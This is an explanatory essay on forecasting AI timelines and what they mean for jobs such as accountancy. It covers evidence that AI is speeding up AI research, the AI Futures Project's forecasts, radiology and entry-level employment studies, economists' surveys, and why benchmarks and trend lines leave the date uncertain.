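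Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one unusually good model to more computing power and investment. The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

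Both Google statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be keeping the trend steady. The difference between the two companies may also be real, which would fit METR's lower figure for all developers combined. But an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend, and so far only Anthropic has let METR make this kind of assessment.

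The amount of code written is a poor measure of the speed of research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Even a real gain in productivity speeds up progress by a smaller factor. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) explains that AI's help doesn't directly give a company more chips or data, and that every experiment draws on the same limited computing power. In Kwa's second equation, if α is 0.25, which is within his range, making software improve 1.7 times as fast requires multiplying research labour by 1.7⁴, or about 8. AI would have to be doing about 88% of research tasks, whereas Kwa had estimated 25–50% for January 2026. Either automation rose very fast in ten months,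 or the equation gives labour too little weight, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

Anthropic's warning threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the removed evidence.

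### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. All of them now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which was very unlikely under their model. So they discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. The median date among the rest was February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date was later, because this implied slower growth.

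Several simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extrapolated the recent improvement in research taste, another the speed-up that staff reported, and another the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. But most of these methods draw on data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their view. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early.

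Since August, the project's forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody deliberately slowing it down. Someone who thinks governments or companies may intervene should expect later dates.

### Sensitivity and independent checks

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model was that changing one input could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to determine the input's value.

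The AI Futures Project largely accepted this, acknowledging in its August update that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The modellers therefore gave the most weight to coding uplift and added a third method, based on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo saw as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

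The agreement between the three methods is only modest support for their results, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Eli Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs.

One problem with the revenue method is that combined revenue growth can speed up even if no company is growing faster than before. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows combined revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the speed-up came from Anthropic, which grows about tenfold a year, making up a larger share of the total.

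The modellers also allow for mistakes they haven't found. In August the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Brendan Halstead lowered his own figure to 60%. In December 2025 Lifland had moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, and put his 90th percentile at 2085. Such adjustments are sensible, but they mean the published forecasts combine the model's output with the modellers' judgement.

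Changes to the equations have also moved the dates by several years. The version behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the December 2025 version gave 2032. The modellers attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, not to new evidence about AI. Eleven months later, the evidence from Anthropic suggested that the revised model had underestimated the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations but couldn't settle on one.

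The AI Futures Model answers general doubts about modelling by arguing that the alternative is to weigh the same considerations by intuition, where nobody can inspect them. Biological anchors supports that defence to some extent, because critics could see which input was weak, and Crox could replace it and get a new date. But the AI Futures Model is less informative about accountancy than about AI research, because the applicant's date depends on the step from research ability to general ability, which it describes as very rough.

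## From what AI can do to what happens to jobs

Even if the accountancy applicant knew exactly when AI would reach general ability, they wouldn't know when firms would start hiring fewer accountants. People have often predicted what would happen to a job directly from what AI could do, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### Three predictions with deadlines

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". (Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans.) His reason, as quoted in The New Republic, was that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" (by 2021), though he allowed that "it might be 10 years" (by 2026).

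Both have passed, and hospitals still want radiologists. Their average US salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). US training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, 4% more than in 2024, according to *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, Slashdot's summary of an article by the researcher Deena Mousa.

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak, argues that Hinton's prediction that AI would learn to read scans was within his expertise, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside his field. The prediction was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was right about the direction but overestimated the speed and focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey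 Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The New Republic's writer, a trainee doctor, knows at least a few people who had already acted on such advice and chosen other careers.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University made a much broader estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The model put 47% of US employment at high risk, meaning "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". For accountants and auditors, it put the probability of automation at 94%.

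The 47% is Frey and Osborne's estimate of what would be technically possible a decade or two after 2013, which means 2023 to 2033. It isn't a forecast of job losses, as readers often assumed, so it isn't refuted by accountants still having jobs. An estimate that has no firm date and doesn't predict employment is very hard to prove wrong, and for the same reason it gives little help to someone choosing a course.

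The most prominent recent prediction is about entry-level office work, where the applicant would start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" in one to five years (quoted in Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). In a 2025 version of the warning, cited in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), he also expected unemployment to reach 10–20%.

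Counting from 2025, that period runs until 2030, so the prediction hasn't failed, but unemployment would have to rise a lot for it to come true. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives US unemployment in November 2026 as 4.0%, or 6.9 million people. With a labour force of the same size, a 10% rate would mean about 17 million. Amodei also said "could" and gave no probability, so the prediction will be hard to score even in 2030.

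### Why radiologists kept their jobs

According to Mousa's article, radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images and most of the rest talking to patients and colleagues, teaching and doing administrative work. A tool that speeds up only image interpretation leaves the other 64% unchanged.

If a task takes a share s of the working day and a tool makes it k times as fast, total output is multiplied by:

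1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose reading scans takes one third of the radiologist's day and becomes ten times as fast. The same work now takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7 of a day, so the radiologist can handle 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as many patients, an increase of only 43%. The table also shows what happens if reading takes two thirds of the day.

| Speed of reading | Output if reading is one third of the job | Output if reading is two thirds of the job |
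| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as fast | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Ten times as fast | 1.43 times | 2.5 times |
| Instantaneous | 1.5 times | 3 times |

The right-hand column may be more accurate for some radiologists. A reader of Understanding AI points out in a comment that the 36% comes from a 2012 study of hospital staff, whereas many radiologists now work from home and rarely see patients. Watts reports an estimate of 67%, along with a model that predicts AI will cut radiologists' hours by a third within five years. If that means a third fewer hours for the same work, demand for scans would have to grow by about 8% a year to keep everyone fully employed.

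The experts interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* attribute the growing demand for radiologists to an ageing population and doctors' greater use of imaging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Hospitals have also gained less from the tools than test results suggested they would. Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital, and only 48% of radiologists use AI at all, although US regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. Even a system that is more accurate than a person on average makes some mistakes that a person wouldn't, so, as the radiologist Curtis Langlotz explains in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, someone has to evaluate each of its decisions. That checking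 takes time, so k is smaller in a hospital than on a benchmark.

### What exposure measures

Economists often rank jobs by their exposure to AI, which is roughly the share of a job's tasks that AI could greatly speed up. Many recent studies use a scale that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. On this scale, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

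Suppose an accountant has ten tasks that each take a tenth of the week. A model alone could halve the time for four of them, it would need extra software to do the same for another four, and the other two wouldn't change. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the accountant's exposure is (4 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 60%.

Suppose the firm buys the software and all eight tasks take half as long. The same work then needs 40% fewer hours. If clients buy no more accounting, the firm needs 40% fewer accountants. If lower prices lead clients to buy two thirds more, it needs the same number, and if they buy more than that, it has to hire. Exposure is 60% in every case, because the measure doesn't include demand. It doesn't include a date either, so the score is the same whether the firm buys the software next month or in 2040.

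Tawil's example of fixed demand is a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Shoppers don't buy more groceries as a result. Demand for legally required audits may be similar, since a company won't commission a second audit just because the first was cheap. Tax and business advice could be different, because many small firms might buy more of it at a lower price.

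High exposure to AI hasn't yet led to a general fall in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations in their US sample grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% across the whole sample. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030, and found no relationship between their answers and how exposed the occupations were.

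### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Exposure shows where people could use AI. To find out whether they do, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. Their second survey, in late 2024, received responses from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

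They then compared changes in chatbot users' pay and hours with changes among similar people who didn't use chatbots, a method called difference-in-differences. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations or among people who used chatbots daily.

Lack of use doesn't explain this. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and trained staff, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. But 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking the AI's output.

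Humlum and Vestergaard also compared employers in Denmark, where young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had cut this employment no more than others had. If AI had caused the decline, the firms that used it most would probably have made the largest cuts.

This result has two limitations. The records stop in December 2024, when AI systems could work alone for far less time than they can now. Comparing users with non-users can also miss effects that spread between firms. If one accounting firm uses AI to lower its fees, a rival without AI may lose clients and stop recruiting, and the lost jobs would then be counted among non-users.

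### Young workers in US payroll data

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They use monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths it rose by 10%. The headline figure compares the first group with where it would be if it had kept pace with the second:

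1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. The gap for young workers is still widening, up from 15% in the data to July 2025, while older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Those who already have jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022. This is more worrying for the accountancy applicant than layoffs would be, because the applicant doesn't have a job yet.

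How people use AI seems to matter more than exposure alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over was common, while their employment in the occupations with the most collaborative use was among the fastest growing.

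Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and other researchers have proposed several alternatives:

- **Interest rates:** US rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes the result, which is a gap of 17.8 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths instead of 17.9. The sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and fits factories better than offices, so this test is weaker than it looks.
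- **The pandemic boom:** Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost 30. The first 13 points of that loss could be a return to normal. The other 17 are harder to explain this way, because the decline continued after late 2022, when the old level had returned.
- **Remote work:** Lambert and Schindler found that the link with AI became much weaker once they allowed for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on the payroll data and the link remained. The two teams' data may simply differ.
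- **Education:** Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample to a statistically insignificant 6. Perhaps something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling. But AI may be best at exactly what people learn from textbooks, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

A more serious problem is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in a large government survey, an estimate whose margin of error included zero. ADP's clients tend to be large, and the main sample leaves out firms that opened after it began, so young people may have found exposed jobs at employers the data don't cover. A decline in entry-level hiring at large, established employers looks fairly well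 supported, but its size nationwide and how much of it is due to AI are much less certain.

The Danish study shows that young people's employment in exposed jobs can fall without any visible link to which firms use AI. It doesn't settle the cause, because it could miss jobs lost at firms that didn't adopt AI, and the US gap has kept widening since the study's records end.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

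The newest US jobs figures are weak, but they aren't clear evidence that AI is the cause. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell slightly because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year.

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes an economist who calls the jobs report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Wage growth does not fit this view well, since hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and employers short of workers would normally have to raise pay faster.

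Neither reading requires AI as an explanation. The largest loss Rainey lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where a language model can do little of the work. Investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs. Monthly figures are also unreliable at first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. A sharp drop in junior accounting jobs could easily go unnoticed in numbers like these.

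### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, much like those in the LEAP survey, and asked how likely each was to match reality best.

| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
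| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers | 14.0% |

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, where an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Yet they expected the economy to stay close to its past trends. Their median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year in both 2030 and 2050.

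The main measure for jobs was the participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or 55% if AI progress is rapid.

Karger and colleagues estimate AI's part in that fall by comparing scenarios. The 2050 forecast was 59.2% with slow AI progress and 55% with rapid progress. Among about 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario, and their typical 80% range for 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

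In November 2026 the rate was 61.8%, so half the fall that economists expected by 2030 had happened in less than two years, though an ageing population could explain much of it.

The forecasts for office work are surprisingly moderate. White-collar jobs made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025, and economists expected that share to be about the same in 2050 even after rapid progress. AI experts expected 18% and superforecasters 16%. A steady share would still mean fewer jobs if the labour force shrank, but the decline would be much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level posts.

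Karger and colleagues then broke down the total spread in the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 39.7% of it, while disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only 0.2%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. An earlier analysis by Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that forecasters differ about AI and largely agree about economics.

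The result is limited partly because each scenario combined office skills with robotics, so two economists could choose "rapid" and picture very different machines. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written explanations showed similar readings of the scenarios. The odds of each scenario also matter little partly because most of these economists expected fairly similar outcomes in all three. But the odds of rapid progress matter a great deal to someone who shares Amodei's view of what capable AI would do to employment.

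Even so, the finding limits how much a better AI timeline could help the applicant. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026 than this survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were hardly different. Economists who agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 can still disagree about whether firms will be hiring accountants.

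### How fast AI will spread

Much of that disagreement is about diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to ordinary use. Tawil places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among those who expect AI to change work over several decades. This group thinks current systems fail on unusual cases, invent facts and don't learn on the job as a new employee would. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit, which takes time however good the software is.

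This view has some historical support. Many of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Radiology and the Danish workplaces fit the same pattern: AI tools are widely available there, but employment and pay have changed little.

The argument for faster change is that AI differs from those technologies. Amodei argues that earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular industries and left obvious work for people to do, such as loading and operating them. AI has improved within a few years and affects junior staff in many fields at once. Employers can also adopt it without building a new factory. Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers took up chatbots faster than any previous technology.

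Financial incentives could also speed up adoption. Leading US lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so clients and firms have a strong reason to use AI wherever it works. Firms that are slow to adopt it may not have decades to reorganise if new competitors build their business around AI from the start.

Fast adoption would leave less time for new kinds of work to appear. Tawil cites research showing that 60% of US jobs in 2018 were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. That is encouraging about the long run, but those occupations appeared over 78 years, which is too long for someone who qualifies in 2029 to wait.

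The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about which obstacles will shrink as AI improves. If firms are held back by faults in the technology, such as invented facts and poor handling of unusual cases, better models will remove the delay, and the date of a capability milestone will be a good guide to when jobs change. But better models won't by themselves change licensing laws, legal liability or a client's wish to deal with a person. If those obstacles matter more, jobs could take decades to change after AI becomes able to do the work.

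Accountancy has both kinds. AI's errors are the main obstacle to automating account reconciliation, while signing an audit opinion requires a licence. Qualified accountants could therefore stay in demand while firms need far fewer trainees, much as Tawil suggests for law and consulting. The applicant would be well protected after qualifying, but might struggle to find the junior post needed to qualify.

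## Why the date stays uncertain

Estimates of AI timelines differ by decades depending on the kind of evidence, partly because each kind measures something different. Some estimates come from surveys and models, and others from prediction platforms such as Metaculus, which combine forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033.

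### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Usual direction of error | Current answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert surveys | What AI researchers and other specialists believe | Too late for language and code since 2022, mixed before that | HLMI: 50% by 2047 (asked in 2023). AGI: about 40% by 2050 (asked in 2026) |
| Prediction platforms | The combined forecast of volunteers | Probably too early, because the target is easier | AGI: about 2033 |
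| Forecasts one to three years ahead | Benchmark scores, revenue and similar figures | Too low when progress speeds up | No date for AGI, but mathematics and revenue ran far ahead of most forecasts |
| Measured trends | The length of well-specified tasks that AI can do | Too early if read as dates for whole jobs | Time horizon doubling every 3.6 months |
| Causal models | How soon the causes of progress will produce a milestone | Both ways: Cotra's 2020 inputs were too slow, and *AI 2027* ran too fast | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary: probably 2027 |
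| Job records | Employment and pay | Late, because they show a change only after employers have acted | Little overall effect, but fewer young people hired into exposed US jobs |

Some of these answers are compatible because the questions differ. Metaculus needs a question that somebody can settle, so it defines AGI by specific tests, and passing those is easier than doing every task better than people. The 2027 date is for AI research and doesn't cover accountancy.

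The forecasting methods are only partly independent, which weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the general movement towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The people who answer surveys and use prediction platforms also know METR's graph well. If the graph is misleading, several rows of the table are wrong for the same reason.

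### Uneven ability

Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" because a system can succeed at something very hard and fail at something easy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems able to answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) describes uneven performance even among the coding agents that speed up the company's own research.

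Some researchers conclude that AGI isn't a threshold anyone can date. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition requiring *every* task is still coherent, since AI reaches AGI when it masters the last one. They accept that this makes progress hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain.

The same problem affects a single job. Suppose an accountant's work consists of five tasks, and each has a 50% chance of being automatable by 2035. The chance that all five are depends on how closely they are linked:

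- if the tasks are independent: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%
- if they all become automatable together or not at all: 50%

The truth is probably in between. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each task has an 80% chance if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. Each task still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance for all five is (0.5 × 0.8⁵) + (0.5 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 16%.

General-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks at once, but METR's November results show the limits of this, with fast gains in coding and weaker results on judgement. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

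Anyone who uses the date for a typical task as the date for the whole job will therefore expect automation too early. With five independent tasks, each would need an 87% chance of being automatable for the whole job to reach 50%. But waiting for the whole-job date can also be a mistake. If the five tasks are independent, there is a 97% chance that *at least one* will be automatable by 2035, and a trainee may spend most of the week on that task.

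Similarly, an AI that usually gets each step of a task right can still often fail at the whole task. If a month-end close has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole close right 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. To get the whole close right 95% of the time, the AI would have to cut its error rate per step from 5% to about 0.25%.

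An impressive demonstration of one step makes automation of the whole process look closer than it is. A low success rate for the whole process can make it look further away than it is, because raising each step's success rate from 95% to 99% can more than double the overall rate. A reviewer who catches and fixes four errors in five would achieve that increase.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. The best model in *APEX-Accounting* met 56.4% of the criteria, with about 14 criteria per task. If it had met each criterion independently with a 56.4% probability, it would have produced a fully correct answer in at least one of eight attempts on roughly 0.3% of tasks. It did so on 21.5%. Some tasks were evidently much easier for it than others, so multiplying average success rates can give far too pessimistic an estimate.

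### No resolved forecasts of the final milestone

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, and skill at answering questions about next year may not carry over to questions about AGI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

Even the arrival of AGI would provide little evidence about which forecasters are well calibrated, because it would resolve only one question and judging calibration requires many.

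Other fields with rare events have partly made up for this by having rival teams rebuild each other's models and look for flaws in them. Sarma and colleagues found little of that in AI forecasting, where a single team or person usually produces each influential model and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results.

Nobody has tested whether a forecaster's published range of dates is wide enough, so a reader should allow for a wider one. The missing track record is no reason to think the forecasts are too early or too late.

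### When benchmarks stop measuring progress

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language-model benchmarks. They took the gap between the first and fifth best scores and divided it by the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance could produce:

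R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. They rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks at 0.7 or more, which they call high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions. For a benchmark with 400 questions and scores of 90% and 88%, this gives an index of 0.96. Using all 400 questions gives 0.44, which counts as only moderate saturation. When they tried the full numbers, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate first than about how many have.

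Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, close to the roughly 90% that human experts get. A forecaster who looked only at MMLU would think AI had nearly stopped improving and would predict dates that are too late.

Time horizons have the same weakness. By March 2026, Cotra was already calling METR's enlarged suite nearly saturated. The full title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues says that capabilities are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure".

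Benchmarks can also make forecast dates too early. Once developers compete on a test, they may train for it, and the score rises faster than the ability it was meant to measure. Test questions can leak into training data too. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training.

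Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that keeping the questions private doesn't help. An AI company may also have access to a supposedly private test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day the company announced o3's score.

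Even if nobody cheats, benchmark tasks are tidier than real work because, as Naam points out, their designers need answers that a program can mark. This also makes the dates too early as forecasts about jobs.

### Breaks in the trend

A forecast based on a trend assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. That assumption failed in 2024, when the doubling time of time horizons roughly halved. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, tentatively links the change to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Forecasters who had extended the old trend gave dates that were too late.

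The next break in the trend could be a slowdown or an acceleration. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, AI developers will run out of high-quality public text written by people. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of how the world works. But performance has improved predictably with more computing power and data over several orders of magnitude, and training on AI-generated text may replace some of the human-written text that runs out. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030.

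To see how much a break can matter, take a milestone ten doublings away:

- doubling every 7 months throughout: 70 months
- doubling every 3.5 months throughout: 35 months
- doubling every 3.5 months for two years, then every 7: about 46 months

A plateau that began after two years could delay the milestone indefinitely, but it wouldn't prove that the limit is permanent. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when every model is stuck at a low score on a benchmark, the benchmark can start to distinguish between models again once a new kind of model appears.

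The measuring method can also change. In January, METR replaced the software it uses to run its tests. On the same tasks, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. All the changes were within METR's margins of error, but a change in method can bend a trend drawn through a handful of recent models even when the pace of AI progress stays the same. Both kinds of break widen the range of possible dates, earlier and later.

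### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about a technology can affect how it develops. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Semiconductor companies planned around that rate, and each knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

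Forecasts of early AGI may bring the real date forward by attracting money and talented people. They can also delay it. If a government believes a forecast of dangerous AI by 2028 and restricts development, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about what would otherwise have happened. Sarma and colleagues describe both effects but estimate neither, so the net direction is unknown.

Career forecasts can also affect the careers they describe. If enough students avoid accountancy because they expect AI to take it over, firms that still need trainees will have fewer applicants. Anyone who ignored the forecast will then find it easier to get a job, for as long as the firms keep hiring.

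### The incentives of forecasters

Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This is some evidence that they expect very capable AI soon, since people who risk their own money have a reason to be careful. But the companies that spend the most are often the ones that publish the earliest dates, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the spending and the forecasts can reinforce each other. A company may also invest without believing that AGI is close, because if it is close, falling behind a competitor would be disastrous.

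OpenAI shows how a company can be forecaster, developer and judge at the same time. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. In a September post with the same main title as its November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

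That definition doesn't include a success rate. According to Faisal, OpenAI's data two months later on tasks assigned by its staff gave an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes. Both can be true if the agents sometimes finish a task of several days but are reliable only on much shorter ones. Still, a reader who saw only the September announcement would probably expect automation sooner than one who saw both.

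Shortly after what Newsroom America describes as a blockbuster IPO (a company's first sale of shares to the public), Anthropic warned that its progress might soon be twice as fast as before. A company with shareholders benefits if people believe its technology is improving quickly. But such a warning could also invite regulation, which may hurt the company, so the motive isn't clear.

Commercial incentives mostly favour early dates, but that doesn't prove the dates are wrong. By Todd's count, company leaders' forecasts have recently been more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had less to gain from optimism. It makes sense to ask for evidence that someone outside the company can check.

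### Is forecasting still worth doing?

Sarma and colleagues take seriously the objection that AI forecasting has too many sources of error to be useful. They compare the field to what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't agree on what counts as evidence or even on which questions to ask. More data may not settle such disagreements.

The objection is stronger against exact dates for AGI than against forecasts for the next year or so, since the AI Digest respondents came close on most benchmarks for 2025. The trend in time horizons is also not very sensitive to measurement error. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fox argues that it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16, as long as the trend continues. At a doubling time of 3.5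 months, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 16 in about six weeks.

That defence depends on the trend continuing, and Cotra's January forecast looked too low within seven weeks. Near-term forecasts seem more reliable about the direction of change than about its size.

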